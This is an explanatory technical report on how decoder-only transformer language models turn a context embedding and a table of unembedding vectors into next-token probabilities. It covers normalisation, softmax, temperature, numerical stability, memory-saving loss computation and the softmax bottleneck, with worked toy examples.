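# How a transformer language model turns a context embedding and unembedding vectors into next-token probabilities

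## The two vectors, and how a transformer makes the one for the context

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. After "Long live the", a good model of English gives "king" a high probability and "of" a low one. To produce text, a computer draws one piece at random according to these probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. Almost all large language models are transformers, a family of neural networks that Google researchers introduced in 2017 for machine translation. This report covers decoder-only transformers, which work from left to right and include OpenAI's GPT series.

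A transformer condenses the whole preceding text into one list of numbers. It also stores a list of numbers for each piece of text it can output. In its last step, it compares the first list with each stored list and gives a higher probability to pieces whose lists match more closely.

These pieces are tokens. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) uses the example "My grandma makes the best apple pie." The sentence has 36 tokens if every character is a token, and 7 if every word is. Using characters makes sequences very long, while using whole words requires a huge list and gives the model no way to handle words outside it. In practice, developers use word pieces. Common words such as "is" get their own tokens, rarer words are split into segments such as "pre" or "cious", and single characters are included as a fallback so that any word can be spelled out. The complete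 list of tokens is the vocabulary, and V is the number of tokens in it. Tokens are case-sensitive, so "king" and "King" are different tokens, and nothing in the list itself connects them.

### Scoring a token with a dot product

A vector is an ordered list of numbers. A vector of two numbers can be drawn as an arrow on a sheet of paper. The vectors in a language model have d numbers, where d is in the hundreds or thousands. The dot product of two vectors multiplies them entry by entry and adds the results, so (0.2, 1.4)·(1, 1) = 0.2 × 1 + 1.4 × 1 = 1.6. It is positive when the two arrows point in roughly the same direction, zero when they are perpendicular, and negative when they point in roughly opposite directions. Lengthening either arrow scales the dot product by the same factor.

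Park, Choe and Veitch (2024), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, write the prediction as

P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x)·γ(y))

Here x is the context, meaning all the text so far, and y is a candidate for the next token. P(y | x) is the probability that y comes next, given x. The context embedding λ(x) (lambda) is the vector of d numbers that the network computes from the context. The unembedding vector γ(y) (gamma) is the vector of d numbers that the model stores for token y. Their dot product is a single number, the logit of y. The function exp turns each logit into a positive number. Dividing these numbers by their total over the vocabulary makes the probabilities sum to one, and the sign ∝ ("is proportional to") means that the formula leaves this division out. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) uses the formula as its general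 definition of a next-token predictor and shows that decoder-only transformers fit it.

The arithmetic is easier to follow in a toy model with two dimensions and four tokens: "king", "queen", "King" and "Queen". Park and colleagues found that Meta's LLaMA-2 ranked these four highest as the next token after "Long live the". The toy model's numbers are invented. Suppose the network has turned "Long live the" into λ(x) = (0.2, 1.4).

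| Token y | γ(y) | Logit λ(x)·γ(y) |
|---|---|---|
| king | (1, 1) | 1.6 |
| queen | (−1, 1) | 1.2 |
| King | (1, −1) | −1.2 |
| Queen | (−1, −1) | −1.6 |

The toy model ranks "king" first, with "queen" close behind and the capitalised forms well below. In this table, the first coordinate separates male words from female ones, and the second separates lower case from upper case. Individual coordinates in real models rarely have such clear meanings.

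### From "Long live the" to a single vector

We assume that each of the three words is one token. The network first looks up an input embedding for each token, a learned vector of d numbers that depends only on the token. It also needs information about word order, because otherwise it would process "Long live the" and "the live Long" as the same input. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, adds a second learned vector to each embedding, one that depends on the token's position in the text. Other models supply the order in other ways. The result is three vectors, one for each position.

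From here on, the network changes the vector at each position only by adding to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. Each layer takes the stream as input, computes something from it, and adds the result back. The layers alternate between two types.

An attention layer moves information between positions. It computes a query vector from the stream at "the", and a key vector and a value vector from the stream at each position up to and including "the". The dot product of the query with each key, after rescaling, determines that position's weight. The layer then takes the weighted average of the values, multiplies it by a learned matrix, and adds the result to the stream at "the". This is how the word "live" can affect what the network predicts two words later. Each attention layer contains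 many of these mechanisms, called heads, which work in parallel, and it adds up their outputs.

A feed-forward layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies that position's vector by a matrix, applies a fixed nonlinear function to each resulting number, multiplies by a second matrix, and adds the result to the stream.

After L pairs of layers, the vector at a position is therefore a plain sum:

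h = e + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + … + a_L + m_L

where e is the starting vector, a₁ is what the first attention layer added, m₁ is what the first feed-forward layer added, and so on. GPT-3 has 96 such pairs, so its h is a sum of 193 terms. The sum is simple but the terms are not, because each layer's contribution depends on everything that earlier layers put into the stream.

Suppose the toy model has one attention layer and one feed-forward layer. At the position of "the", the starting vector is (1, −1). The attention layer adds (6, 2) and the feed-forward layer adds (−6, 6), so the stream ends at h = (1, 7).

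### The final normalisation

That vector is not yet λ(x). Before any scoring, the network rescales it, and it does so in one of two ways. The older is LayerNorm, which Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, devised to make training faster and more stable. In a transformer it takes this form:

LayerNorm(h) = g ⊙ (h − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + b

The number μ is the mean of the d entries of h, and σ² is their variance. The constant ε, around 0.00001, guards against division by zero. The gain g and the bias b are learned vectors with d entries each, and ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. (Many papers write γ for the gain. It has nothing to do with the unembedding vector γ(y).)

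Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, suspected that subtracting the mean contributes little, and dropped it:

RMSNorm(h) = g ⊙ h / RMS(h), where RMS(h) = √((h₁² + h₂² + … + h_d²) / d)

When the entries of h average zero, the two formulas give the same result, leaving aside ε and b. In one of their tests, on a recurrent translation network, RMSNorm scored within 0.2 points of LayerNorm on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, and cut the time for a thousand training steps from 665 seconds to 501. The time saved ranged from 7% to 64% across the models they tried. Modern language models such as Llama, Mistral and Qwen all use RMSNorm, the simpler of the two, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

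The toy model also uses RMSNorm, with both gains set to 1. The root mean square of (1, 7) is √((1 + 49)/2) = 5, so λ(x) = (1/5, 7/5) = (0.2, 1.4), the vector in the table above. LayerNorm would be useless here because removing the mean and fixing the spread turns any two unequal numbers into (1, −1) or (−1, 1), before the gain and bias are applied. With thousands of dimensions, losing two degrees of freedom hardly matters.

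Multiplying h by ten, to (10, 70), leaves λ(x) at (0.2, 1.4). Before applying the gain, RMSNorm rescales every vector to length √d, so only the direction of the final stream carries information about the context. Scaling up the stream therefore can't put more probability on the favoured token. For that, the network has to turn the stream towards that token's vector, or training has to enlarge the gain or the unembedding vectors.

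LayerNorm's bias b is the same for every context, so it adds a fixed term b·γ(y), positive or negative, to the logit of each token y. A model can use this to favour common words. RMSNorm has no such term, so a model that uses it has to get the same effect some other way.

### One prediction at every position

The network produces three final vectors for "Long live the", one per position. λ(x) is the last one, because only that vector can depend on the whole context. When an attention layer in a decoder-only transformer computes the weights for a position, it sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. Because of this masking, the vector at "Long" depends only on "Long", and the vector at "live" depends only on "Long live".

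The other two vectors are context embeddings as well, for shorter contexts. The first is λ("Long") and the second is λ("Long live"). Training exploits this. Give the network the text "Long live the king", and a single pass yields a prediction of "live" from the first position, of "the" from the second and of "king" from the third. In the training procedure that Phuong and Hutter set out, the quantity to minimise is the sum

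−log P(x₂ | x₁) − log P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) − … − log P(x_ℓ | x₁, …, x_{ℓ−1})

for a text of ℓ tokens x₁ to x_ℓ. One pass over a text of a thousand tokens thus supplies 999 exercises, where a procedure that scored only the last position would get one.

Without the mask, the attention layers could fetch each next token from the position immediately to the right, and the network would learn to copy instead of predict. Google's BERT, a transformer from 2018, has no such mask, so its training procedure hides a random selection of tokens and scores the network only on its predictions of those.

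To generate text, the program draws a token from the prediction at the last position and appends it to the text as the new last token. It doesn't need the predictions at earlier positions, because the text already contains the tokens that come next. The attention layers still use the keys and values from those positions.

### Two things with the name "embedding"

Writers on language models use "embedding" for different vectors. Phuong and Hutter use "token embedding" for the vector looked up for an input token. Park and colleagues and Marconato and colleagues use "embedding" for λ(x), at the network's output end. Elhage and colleagues note that many people also use the word for the residual stream in between, but they avoid that use because the stream often holds information about tokens other than the one at its own position.

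For example, the input embedding of "the" is the same vector in "Long live the" and in "She parked the". The context embeddings λ("Long live the") and λ("She parked the") are different vectors, because one should match "king" and the other "car". Neither context embedding has to resemble the input embedding of "the", even though both contexts end in that word.

The term "unembedding" can mislead too, because the unembedding vectors are used to predict the next token, not to recover the current one. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a transformer that has no layers, which looks up the current token's input embedding and scores it directly against the unembedding vectors. Training pushes this model towards the statistics of adjacent words, so that "Barack" leads to "Obama". If unembedding reversed the input lookup, the model would predict that every word repeats itself. Some models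 use the same table for input embeddings and unembedding vectors, but the network's task is still to get from the current token to the next.

### A computed vector and a stored table

The two vectors in the dot product have the same length, but the model obtains them in different ways. It computes the context's vector, λ(x), afresh for each context, because there are too many contexts to store a vector for each one. With LLaMA-2's vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, there are some 33 trillion contexts of just three tokens, and models handle contexts of many thousands of tokens. The model uses nearly all of its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, to compute λ(x).

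The unembedding vectors are the rows of the unembedding matrix, a table with V rows and d columns that programmers also call the output layer or LM head. The table is fixed after training, and the row for "king" is the same whether the context is about a coronation or a game of chess, so the context affects the prediction only through λ(x).

The size of the table is V × d. Here are the figures for a model from 2023 and two open-weight models from 2025, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b:

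| Model | d | V | Numbers in the unembedding matrix | All parameters | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 4,096 | 32,000 | 131 million | 6.7 billion | 1.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4,096 | 151,936 | 622 million | 8.2 billion | 7.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2,880 | 201,088 | 579 million | 117 billion | 0.5% |

Qwen3-8B has the same d as LLaMA-2 7B but nearly five times the vocabulary, so the table takes up a much larger part of a model of similar size. The table in gpt-oss-120b is almost as large as Qwen3-8B's but is a tiny fraction of the whole model. In all three models V is far greater than d, so tens or hundreds of thousands of token vectors lie in a space of a few thousand dimensions.

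### Ancestors of the design

The split into a context vector and a table of word vectors is older than the transformer. In *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* (2003), Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues looked up a learned vector for each of the last few words and passed these vectors through one hidden layer. They then scored every word in a vocabulary of around 17,000 by taking the dot product of the hidden layer's output with that word's row in a separate matrix and adding a constant for the word. (Appending a 1 to the context vector and the constant to the word's vector puts this score in the modern form.) In *Three New Graphical Models for Statistical Language Modelling* (2007), Mnih and Hinton proposed what is now called the log-bilinear model. It has no hidden layer, and its context vector is the sum of the preceding words' vectors, each multiplied by a matrix for its position. The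 original used one table of vectors for both context words and target words, while the version in *A Fast and Simple Algorithm for Training Neural Probabilistic Language Models* (2012) has a separate table for each. The basic formula of word2vec, the system that made word vectors popular, appears in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013). It is a softmax over dot products between one word's "input" vector and the "output" vectors of all the words that might appear near it. The context is a single word, so λ(x) is a table lookup. With vocabularies of 100,000 to 10 million words, training that softmax directly took too much computation. Word2vec's developers instead trained it in a way that applied a further nonlinear function to the score, so *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) excludes it, as trained, from the mathematical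 family that includes the log-bilinear model and later models of this form. Transformers kept the dot product but compute the context vector with a deep network instead of a few simple operations.

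## How dot products become probabilities

Multiplying the unembedding matrix by λ(x) gives the logits of all V tokens at once. The softmax is the step that turns them into probabilities, by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum:

P(y | x) = exp(λ(x)·γ(y)) / Σ exp(λ(x)·γ(y′))

The sum runs over every token y′ in the vocabulary. Its natural logarithm is the log-normaliser:

A(λ) = log Σ exp(λ·γ(y′))

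The softmax can be written as P(y | x) = exp(λ·γ(y) − A(λ)), where A(λ) is the log of the softmax's denominator. This is the form that *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) starts from. A token's log-probability is therefore its logit, λ·γ(y), minus A(λ), which is the same for every token in a given context. The logit alone doesn't determine the token's probability, because A(λ) depends on the context and the whole vocabulary.

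The toy model's vocabulary now has French words in place of the capitalised ones, and its vectors are new. Their first coordinate is −1 for male words and 1 for female ones, and their second is −1 for English and 1 for French. For "Long live the", the network computes λ = (−0.5, −1).

| Token y | γ(y) | Logit λ·γ(y) | exp(logit) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | (−1, −1) | 1.5 | 4.482 | 0.644 |
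| queen | (1, −1) | 0.5 | 1.649 | 0.237 |
| roi | (−1, 1) | −0.5 | 0.607 | 0.087 |
| reine | (1, 1) | −1.5 | 0.223 | 0.032 |

The exponentials add up to 6.960, so A(λ) = log 6.960 = 1.940. The log-probability of "king" is 1.5 − 1.940 = −0.440, so its probability is exp(−0.440) = 0.644.

No token gets a probability of exactly zero, because the exponential of any number is positive. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024) uses this fact to show that a model can, in principle, follow any text with any token.

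### Comparing two tokens

Dividing one token's probability by another's cancels the sum in the denominator. The logarithm of the ratio, the log-odds, is then a difference of two logits:

log [P(y₁ | x) / P(y₂ | x)] = λ(x)·(γ(y₁) − γ(y₂))

The log-odds are linear in λ(x), and the coefficients are the difference between the two tokens' unembedding vectors. The other V − 2 tokens don't affect the log-odds.

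The vector for "queen" minus the vector for "king" is (2, 0), and its dot product with λ is −1, which is the log-odds of "queen" against "king". The vector for "reine" minus the vector for "roi" is also (2, 0), so the log-odds are the same. In both languages the female word is e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37 times as probable as the male one. If the next token is known to be "king" or "queen", the probability of "queen" is therefore 0.27, and if it is known to be "roi" or "reine", the probability of "reine" is also 0.27.

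Two pairs of words can have the same log-odds but different probabilities. "Queen" has a probability of 0.237 and "reine" only 0.032, because the model assigns little total probability to the French pair when the context is in English.

Because the probabilities must sum to one, raising one of them lowers the rest. Suppose the logit of "king" rises from 1.5 to 2.5 and the other three stay put. The probability of "king" goes up to 0.831, and "queen", "roi" and "reine" fall to 0.112, 0.041 and 0.015. All three shrink by the same factor, 0.47, so the odds among them are what they were. A token can thus lose probability although its own logit hasn't moved, and anyone who wants to know whether a change to the network favoured "queen" over "king" does better to look at the log-odds than at the probability of "queen". (In a real model, a change in λ(x) moves nearly all the logits at once.)

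### Adding the same vector to every token

Adding a fixed vector β to every unembedding vector leaves the probabilities unchanged in every context. Each logit changes by the same amount, λ·β, so each exponential is multiplied by the same factor, exp(λ·β), which cancels between the numerator and the denominator.

In the toy model, adding (3, 0) to all four vectors lowers every logit by 1.5, to 0, −1, −2 and −3. The exponentials are now 1, 0.368, 0.135 and 0.050, which sum to 1.553, so the first token's probability is still 1/1.553 = 0.644. A(λ) also falls by 1.5, from 1.940 to 0.440.

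It follows that the zero point of the unembedding space has no meaning, as Park and colleagues point out. A positive logit isn't evidence that the model favours a token, and neither the length of a single γ(y) nor its angle to λ(x) says much until one knows where the other tokens' vectors lie. Differences between unembedding vectors don't have this problem. (They still depend on the choice of coordinates, a separate freedom.)

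The same cancellation limits what an outsider can recover from a model's output. Many providers return log-probabilities but not logits. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) explains that subtracting the average log-probability over the vocabulary from each log-probability gives each logit minus the average logit. The average logit can't be recovered, but it has no effect on the predictions.

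### Length, angle and confidence

A dot product equals the product of the two lengths and the cosine of the angle between the vectors:

λ·γ(y) = ‖λ‖ ‖γ(y)‖ cos θ

Lengthening λ without changing its direction multiplies every logit by the same factor. The logits keep their order, so the most probable token stays the same, but the gaps between logits widen and the distribution sharpens. The most probable token can change only if λ changes direction. *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (2022) proves, for classifiers in general, that multiplying all logits by a number above 1 never changes the most probable class and never lowers its probability.

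But the network can't lengthen λ at will. With RMSNorm, the possible context embeddings lie on a sphere of radius √d that the gain stretches into an ellipsoid. Finlayson and colleagues use the fact that the logits, too, must then lie on an ellipsoid. It also means that the logits have a maximum, and with them the model's confidence. If every logit lies between −B and B, the best case for a token is a logit of B while all the others are at −B, which gives

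P(y | x) ≤ 1 / (1 + (V − 1) exp(−2B))

In the toy model, every token vector has length 1.41. If both gains are 0.79, every λ has length 1.12 and B is 1.58. The formula then gives a ceiling of 0.887, but the true ceiling is lower because no single λ can give all three rivals a dot product of −B. The highest probability any context can give "king" is 0.688, which occurs when λ is (−0.79, −0.79) and points in the same direction as the vector for "king". If training doubled the gains, this maximum would rise to 0.920.

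The limit is much looser in a large model. With d = 4,096 and gains of 1, λ has length 64, so a token vector of length 1 can give a logit as high as 64. exp(64) is about 6 × 10²⁷.

Even though λ has a fixed length, a network can produce a less confident prediction by turning λ towards a point between the candidates, or by putting part of the length into directions that the unembedding matrix ignores. Suppose the toy model has a third coordinate that is zero in all four token vectors. When the final residual stream is large in that coordinate, normalisation shrinks the other two. If it halves them, the four probabilities flatten to 0.455, 0.276, 0.167 and 0.102, and their order doesn't change.

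Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found that real networks do this. In GPT-2 Small, where d is 768, about a dozen directions of the residual stream have almost no effect on the logits. Certain neurons in the last feed-forward layer (a neuron is one entry of the layer's intermediate vector) have large output weights that point almost entirely into those directions. The researchers tested these "entropy neurons" by setting one neuron at a time to its average value and measuring how much the model's loss changed, first normally and then with the divisor in the final LayerNorm held at its original value. Holding the divisor fixed made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but it made a large difference for six entropy neurons and removed most of the effect for some of them. Entropy neurons therefore act on the output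 mainly by changing how much LayerNorm shrinks the rest of the residual stream.

Stolfo and colleagues also found such neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA-2 7B. A later experiment supports their explanation. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that knocking out the three strongest of these neurons barely changes the loss in versions of GPT-2 without LayerNorm.

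### Temperature

Whoever runs a model can adjust its confidence from outside by dividing λ(x), and hence every logit, by a positive number T, the temperature:

P_T(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x)·γ(y) / T)

At T = 1 nothing changes. At T = 0.5 the toy model's λ becomes (−1, −2), the logits double to 3, 1, −1 and −3, and the probabilities become 0.865, 0.117, 0.016 and 0.002. The log-odds of "queen" against "king" go from −1 to −2. The top probability of 0.865 can exceed the ceiling of 0.688 because the division by T comes after the final normalisation, which sets that ceiling.

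As T approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 1 (unless there is a tie), and as T grows, all tokens approach the same probability, 1/V. The name "temperature" comes from statistical physics, where the same formula gives the probability that a system at temperature T is in a state with energy −λ·γ(y). *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) states that raising the temperature always increases the entropy of the next-token distribution (the average of −log P, a measure of uncertainty), except when all the logits are equal. It also states that one can apply a temperature without seeing the logits, by raising each probability to the power 1/T and dividing by the sum of the results.

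Mattei and Loureiro show that raising the temperature, the usual advice for getting more varied text, can make whole texts less varied even though it spreads probability more evenly at each token. Suppose that at T = 1 the first token is A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. After A there are a thousand equally likely continuations, and after B there is practically only one. The entropy of the whole text is 6.5 nats. At T = 2 the model chooses A only 75% of the time, and the thousand continuations after A are still equally likely. The entropy drops to 5.7 nats because more texts start with B and then continue in practically the same way.

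*The Geometry of Language Model Logits* (2026) found that the highest logits fall roughly in a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of their rank r. If the slope is −α, the corresponding probabilities are roughly proportional to 1/r^α, the same form as Zipf's law for word frequencies. A temperature of T changes the exponent to α/T, so lowering the temperature makes the probabilities drop more steeply with rank.

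### Rounding errors

In the common 32-bit floating-point format, exp(z) overflows once z passes about 88. Standard software libraries therefore subtract the largest logit from every logit before exponentiating, which doesn't change the probabilities. The largest exponential is then exp(0) = 1, so nothing can overflow.

Rounding can still cause errors after the subtraction when one token is far ahead, as Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026) describe in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*. The sum is then 1 plus a remainder, and if the remainder is small enough, the computer rounds the sum to exactly 1. With logits of 9, −9 and −9, the standard code returns a probability of 1 and a loss of 0 for the first token. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format that is common in training, this already happens when the true probability is around 0.996. The correct token then provides no training signal,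 though the wrong tokens still do. Barron and colleagues avoid this by keeping the 1 out of the sum and computing log(1 + s) with a function that is accurate even when the remainder s is tiny. *Property-Based Testing for Robust Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (2026) soon showed that their code fails on logits as extreme as 10³⁰⁸ and −10³⁰⁸, and supplied a version that handles them.

Subtracting the maximum also cannot recover precision that large logits have already lost to rounding. Between 128 and 256, bfloat16 can represent only whole numbers. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026) gives the example of one logit at 128.5 and ten at 128. The first token should have a probability of 0.142, but if its logit is rounded to 128, all eleven tokens get 0.091. Logits of 0.5 and 0 would give the same probabilities as the original logits in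 exact arithmetic, and bfloat16 can represent both values without rounding.

Logits can drift like this during long training runs. The optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters, tends to push all the unembedding vectors in a shared direction, which moves the average logit away from zero. In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) trained models of 28 million parameters at a deliberately high learning rate and varied only the precision of the output layer. The runs with a bfloat16 output layer seemed stable for a long time, then broke down and never recovered. The 32-bit runs stayed stable with all five random seeds, even though their logits grew too. This is good evidence that rounding caused the breakdowns, rather than the drift itself, at least in small models under these conditions.

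More precision is expensive, so developers usually try to keep the logits small. They have three main ways of doing it.

Stollenwerk and colleagues compute the average of the unembedding vectors after every training step and subtract it from each one. This keeps the average logit at zero and, by the argument about β, leaves every probability unchanged.

A more common method is z-loss, which became known through Google's PaLM model in 2022. It adds a penalty of 0.0001 × A(λ)² to the training loss. Adding a constant to all logits adds the same constant to A(λ) but leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the penalty can move A(λ) towards 0 without affecting them. At A(λ) = 0, each logit equals the token's log-probability. The penalty has little effect on logits far below zero, because their exponentials add little to the sum. In tests by Stollenwerk and colleagues on models of up to 221 million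 parameters, some z-loss runs still diverged at the highest learning rates, where centring the vectors prevented serious instability.

The third method changes the model itself. *Gemma 2* (2024), Google's report on its open-weight models, replaces each final logit z with 30 tanh(z/30), which always lies between −30 and 30. This soft cap barely changes small logits but compresses large ones. With a vocabulary of 256,000, it still allows a probability within about 2 × 10⁻²¹ of 1, so it doesn't limit confidence in practice. The method is still in use. *Limite 1B* (2026) describes a new model that uses a similar curve to compress its logits into the range from 0 to 23.

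A soft cap preserves the ranking of the tokens, but the formula for log-odds no longer holds exactly, and adding the same constant to every logit before the cap now changes the probabilities. For example, Gemma 2's cap leaves logits of 0 and 5 separated by 4.95, but logits of 20 and 25 by only 2.98. The cap can also make linear approximations of the output step less accurate. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) tested a formula that uses such an approximation to estimate the largest effect that an intervention on a model's internal vectors could have. The formula's typical error was 2% to 6% in models without a cap and 28% in Gemma 2. The cap caused most, but not all, of the difference.

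### The memory for V logits per position

When generating text, the model computes one list of 256,000 logits at a time, which takes little memory. During training, it computes a list at every position, so a batch of 8,192 tokens has 2.1 billion logits, and the standard code stores several arrays of that size.

Wijmans, Huval and colleagues (2024), in *Cut Your Losses in Large-Vocabulary Language Models*, noticed that the loss doesn't require the full list. For a correct next token y it is

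−log P(y | x) = A(λ) − λ·γ(y)

This takes one logit and the log-normaliser, which a program can compute piece by piece. *From Projection to Prediction* (2025) describes a version that goes through the vocabulary and stores only two numbers per position: the largest logit so far, m, and the sum s of exp(logit − m) over the logits so far. If the next logit z is larger than m, the program multiplies s by exp(m − z), adds 1, and replaces m with z. Otherwise it adds exp(z − m) to s. At the end, the log-normaliser is A(λ) = m + log s. In the toy model that is 1.5 + log 1.553 = 1.940, whatever the order of the tokens.

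Wijmans and colleagues' method, Cut Cross-Entropy, works through the vocabulary in blocks within the processor's small, fast on-chip memory. They measured it on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model with a batch of 8,192 tokens:

| | Memory for the loss | Memory for loss and gradient | Time for loss and gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PyTorch code | 24,000 MB | 28,000 MB | 208 ms |
| Cut Cross-Entropy | 1 MB | 1,164 MB | 145 ms |

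Of the 1,164 MB, 1,161 MB hold the gradient (the numbers used to adjust the vectors), which any method has to store. The program is fast partly because it skips most of the vocabulary when it computes the gradient. It can do this because by about the 50th most likely token, the average softmax probability has fallen below 1/4,096, too little to matter in bfloat16. This shortcut worked well for fine-tuning, but it hurt the results in training from scratch because rare tokens got no updates, so Wijmans and colleagues switched part of it off there.

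### Why the exponential

Many functions turn numbers into positive ones, but two arguments from outside machine learning single out the exponential. *Emergence of the Transformer Architecture as the Score of Entropic Laws* (Greco, 2026) uses both to derive the softmax inside attention layers. The same arguments apply equally to the output step.

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959 that the odds of choosing one option over another shouldn't depend on which other options are available. If all the probabilities are positive, this holds exactly when each option has a fixed score and the probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the scores. Luce's axiom is doubtful as a general claim about choice. If the token "King" were added to a vocabulary of "king" and "queen", you would expect its probability to come mostly from "king", but under the axiom the probabilities of both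 would shrink by the same proportion. This matters less for a language model, because the vocabulary is fixed and training adjusts all the vectors with every token already present.

The other argument uses maximum entropy. Suppose all you know about the next token is its average unembedding vector, Σ P(y) γ(y). Many distributions have that average, and the least committal is the one with the highest entropy. We find it by maximising −Σ P(y) log P(y) while holding the average and the total probability fixed, with a vector of multipliers λ for the first constraint. Setting the derivative for each token to zero gives log P(y) = λ·γ(y) + constant, which is the softmax in log form. In this reading, the context embedding is λ, the vector of multipliers that enforces the average.

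The toy model's average vector is (−0.46, −0.76). Its coordinates determine only the probability that the next word is female, 0.269, and the probability that it is English, 0.881. In the highest-entropy distribution with these probabilities, gender and language are independent, so "queen" has probability 0.269 × 0.881 = 0.237, as in the table.

Distributions of the form exp(λ·γ(y) − A(λ)) make up an exponential family, as do the normal and Poisson distributions. The gradient of A(λ) is the average of the unembedding vectors γ(y), weighted by the probabilities of their tokens. This keeps the mathematics of training simple.

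The alternatives give up some of these properties. Sparsemax subtracts a threshold from every logit and sets negative results to zero, with the threshold chosen so that the rest sum to one. It can rule tokens out entirely, which is sometimes desirable. In the toy model the threshold is 0.5, so "king" gets probability 1 and the others 0. If the text then continues with "queen", the loss −log 0 is infinite, and the usual training procedure fails. Squaring the logits instead of exponentiating them can make the sum over the vocabulary easier to compute, because it reduces to a formula with about d² terms, however large V is. But squaring ignores the sign, so "Reine", with a logit of −1.5, would be as probable as "king", with a logit of 1.5, at 0.45 each.

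Softmax can produce any list of positive probabilities, because any such list is the softmax of its own logarithms. But a transformer can't set all V logits freely, because it has to compute them from the d numbers in λ(x).

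## How much a narrow vector can express

In Qwen3-8B, the vocabulary size V is 151,936 and the embedding dimension d is only 4,096, so the model cannot produce most lists of logits, however good the rest of the network is.

### The rank of the logit table

Imagine a table with a row for every context, a column for every token, and the logit λ(x)·γ(y) in each cell. The rank of a table is the smallest number of lists from which one can build every column by scaling and adding. For the logit table, the rank is at most d. To see this, write out the dot product:

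λ(x)·γ(y) = λ₁(x)γ₁(y) + λ₂(x)γ₂(y) + … + λ_d(x)γ_d(y)

In the column for a token y, the numbers γ₁(y) to γ_d(y) stay the same, and only the coordinates of λ(x) change from row to row. The column is therefore γ₁(y) times the list of all first coordinates, plus γ₂(y) times the list of all second coordinates, and so on. These d lists are the same for every token, so every column in the table is a weighted sum of them.

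A log-probability is a logit minus A(λ(x)), which is constant along each row. The log-probability table is therefore the logit table with the same list of A(λ(x)) values subtracted from every column. The logit table has rank at most d, and subtracting this list can raise the rank by at most 1, so the log-probability table has rank at most d + 1.

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017) proved this limit and named it in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*. If a language's true log-probabilities have rank above d + 1, every model of width d gets the probabilities wrong for at least one context, whatever network computes λ(x). (A soft cap like Gemma 2's, which acts on the logits afterwards, can raise the rank of the model's log-probabilities.) The limit also lets outsiders infer d from a model's outputs, as *Inferring the model dimension of API protected LLMs* explains.

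In the toy model with "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine", d is 2, so the log-probability table has a rank of at most 3, although four columns could have a rank of 4. The lost freedom takes the form of an equation. The vectors for "king" and "reine" add up to (0, 0), and so do those for "queen" and "roi". In every context, therefore,

P(king) × P(reine) = P(queen) × P(roi)

For "Long live the", both sides of the equation are 0.021. The toy model can't give "king" and "reine" a probability of 45% each, even in a context where that would be the right prediction. Whenever "king" and "reine" are equally probable, the equation makes "queen" and "roi" together at least as probable as "king" and "reine" together, so neither "king" nor "reine" can exceed 25%.

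*Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks* (2023) gives the same kind of example with "king", "queen", "woman" and "man". It cites Chang and McCallum (2022) for the general result that when some words' vectors lie in a small subspace, no single context vector can produce certain distributions with several peaks.

### Mixing several softmaxes

Yang and colleagues suspected that real language has a far higher rank than d + 1, because predictions depend on context in many ways. After "north", "korea" is likely in an article on international politics and unlikely in a textbook on American history. If the rank were only a few hundred, a few hundred basic patterns would account for every next-token distribution in the language, and they knew of nothing like that in linguistics. They couldn't test the idea directly, because nobody has the true distributions.

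Their remedy was the mixture of softmaxes. The network computes K context vectors instead of one, applies the softmax to each with the same unembedding matrix, and averages the probabilities with weights π that also depend on the context:

P(y | x) = π₁P₁(y | x) + … + π_K P_K(y | x)

The averaging has to come after the softmax. An average of K context vectors is another vector of d numbers, so the proof above applies to it. But the logarithm of an average of probabilities is not a sum of d products plus a term for the row.

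Luo, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Onóna*, give a small example with d = 1 and three tokens. One softmax uses the token vectors 0, 1 and 2, the other gives every token 1/3, and the model averages them equally. The probabilities in three contexts are:

| λ | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| log 2 | 10/42 | 13/42 | 19/42 |
| 0 | 14/42 | 14/42 | 14/42 |
| −log 2 | 19/42 | 13/42 | 10/42 |

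The logarithms of these nine numbers form a table of rank 3. A single softmax with d = 1 can't exceed rank 2.

Yang and colleagues tested their mixture on recurrent networks, the standard language models of the time. On Penn Treebank, a small dataset with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, they measured a rank of 400 for an ordinary softmax with d = 400, and 9,981 for a mixture of 15 softmaxes with d = 280. Perplexity (the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better) fell from 57.3 to 54.4, even though the mixture model had slightly fewer parameters. On a much larger dataset, perplexity fell from 42.8 to 37.1.

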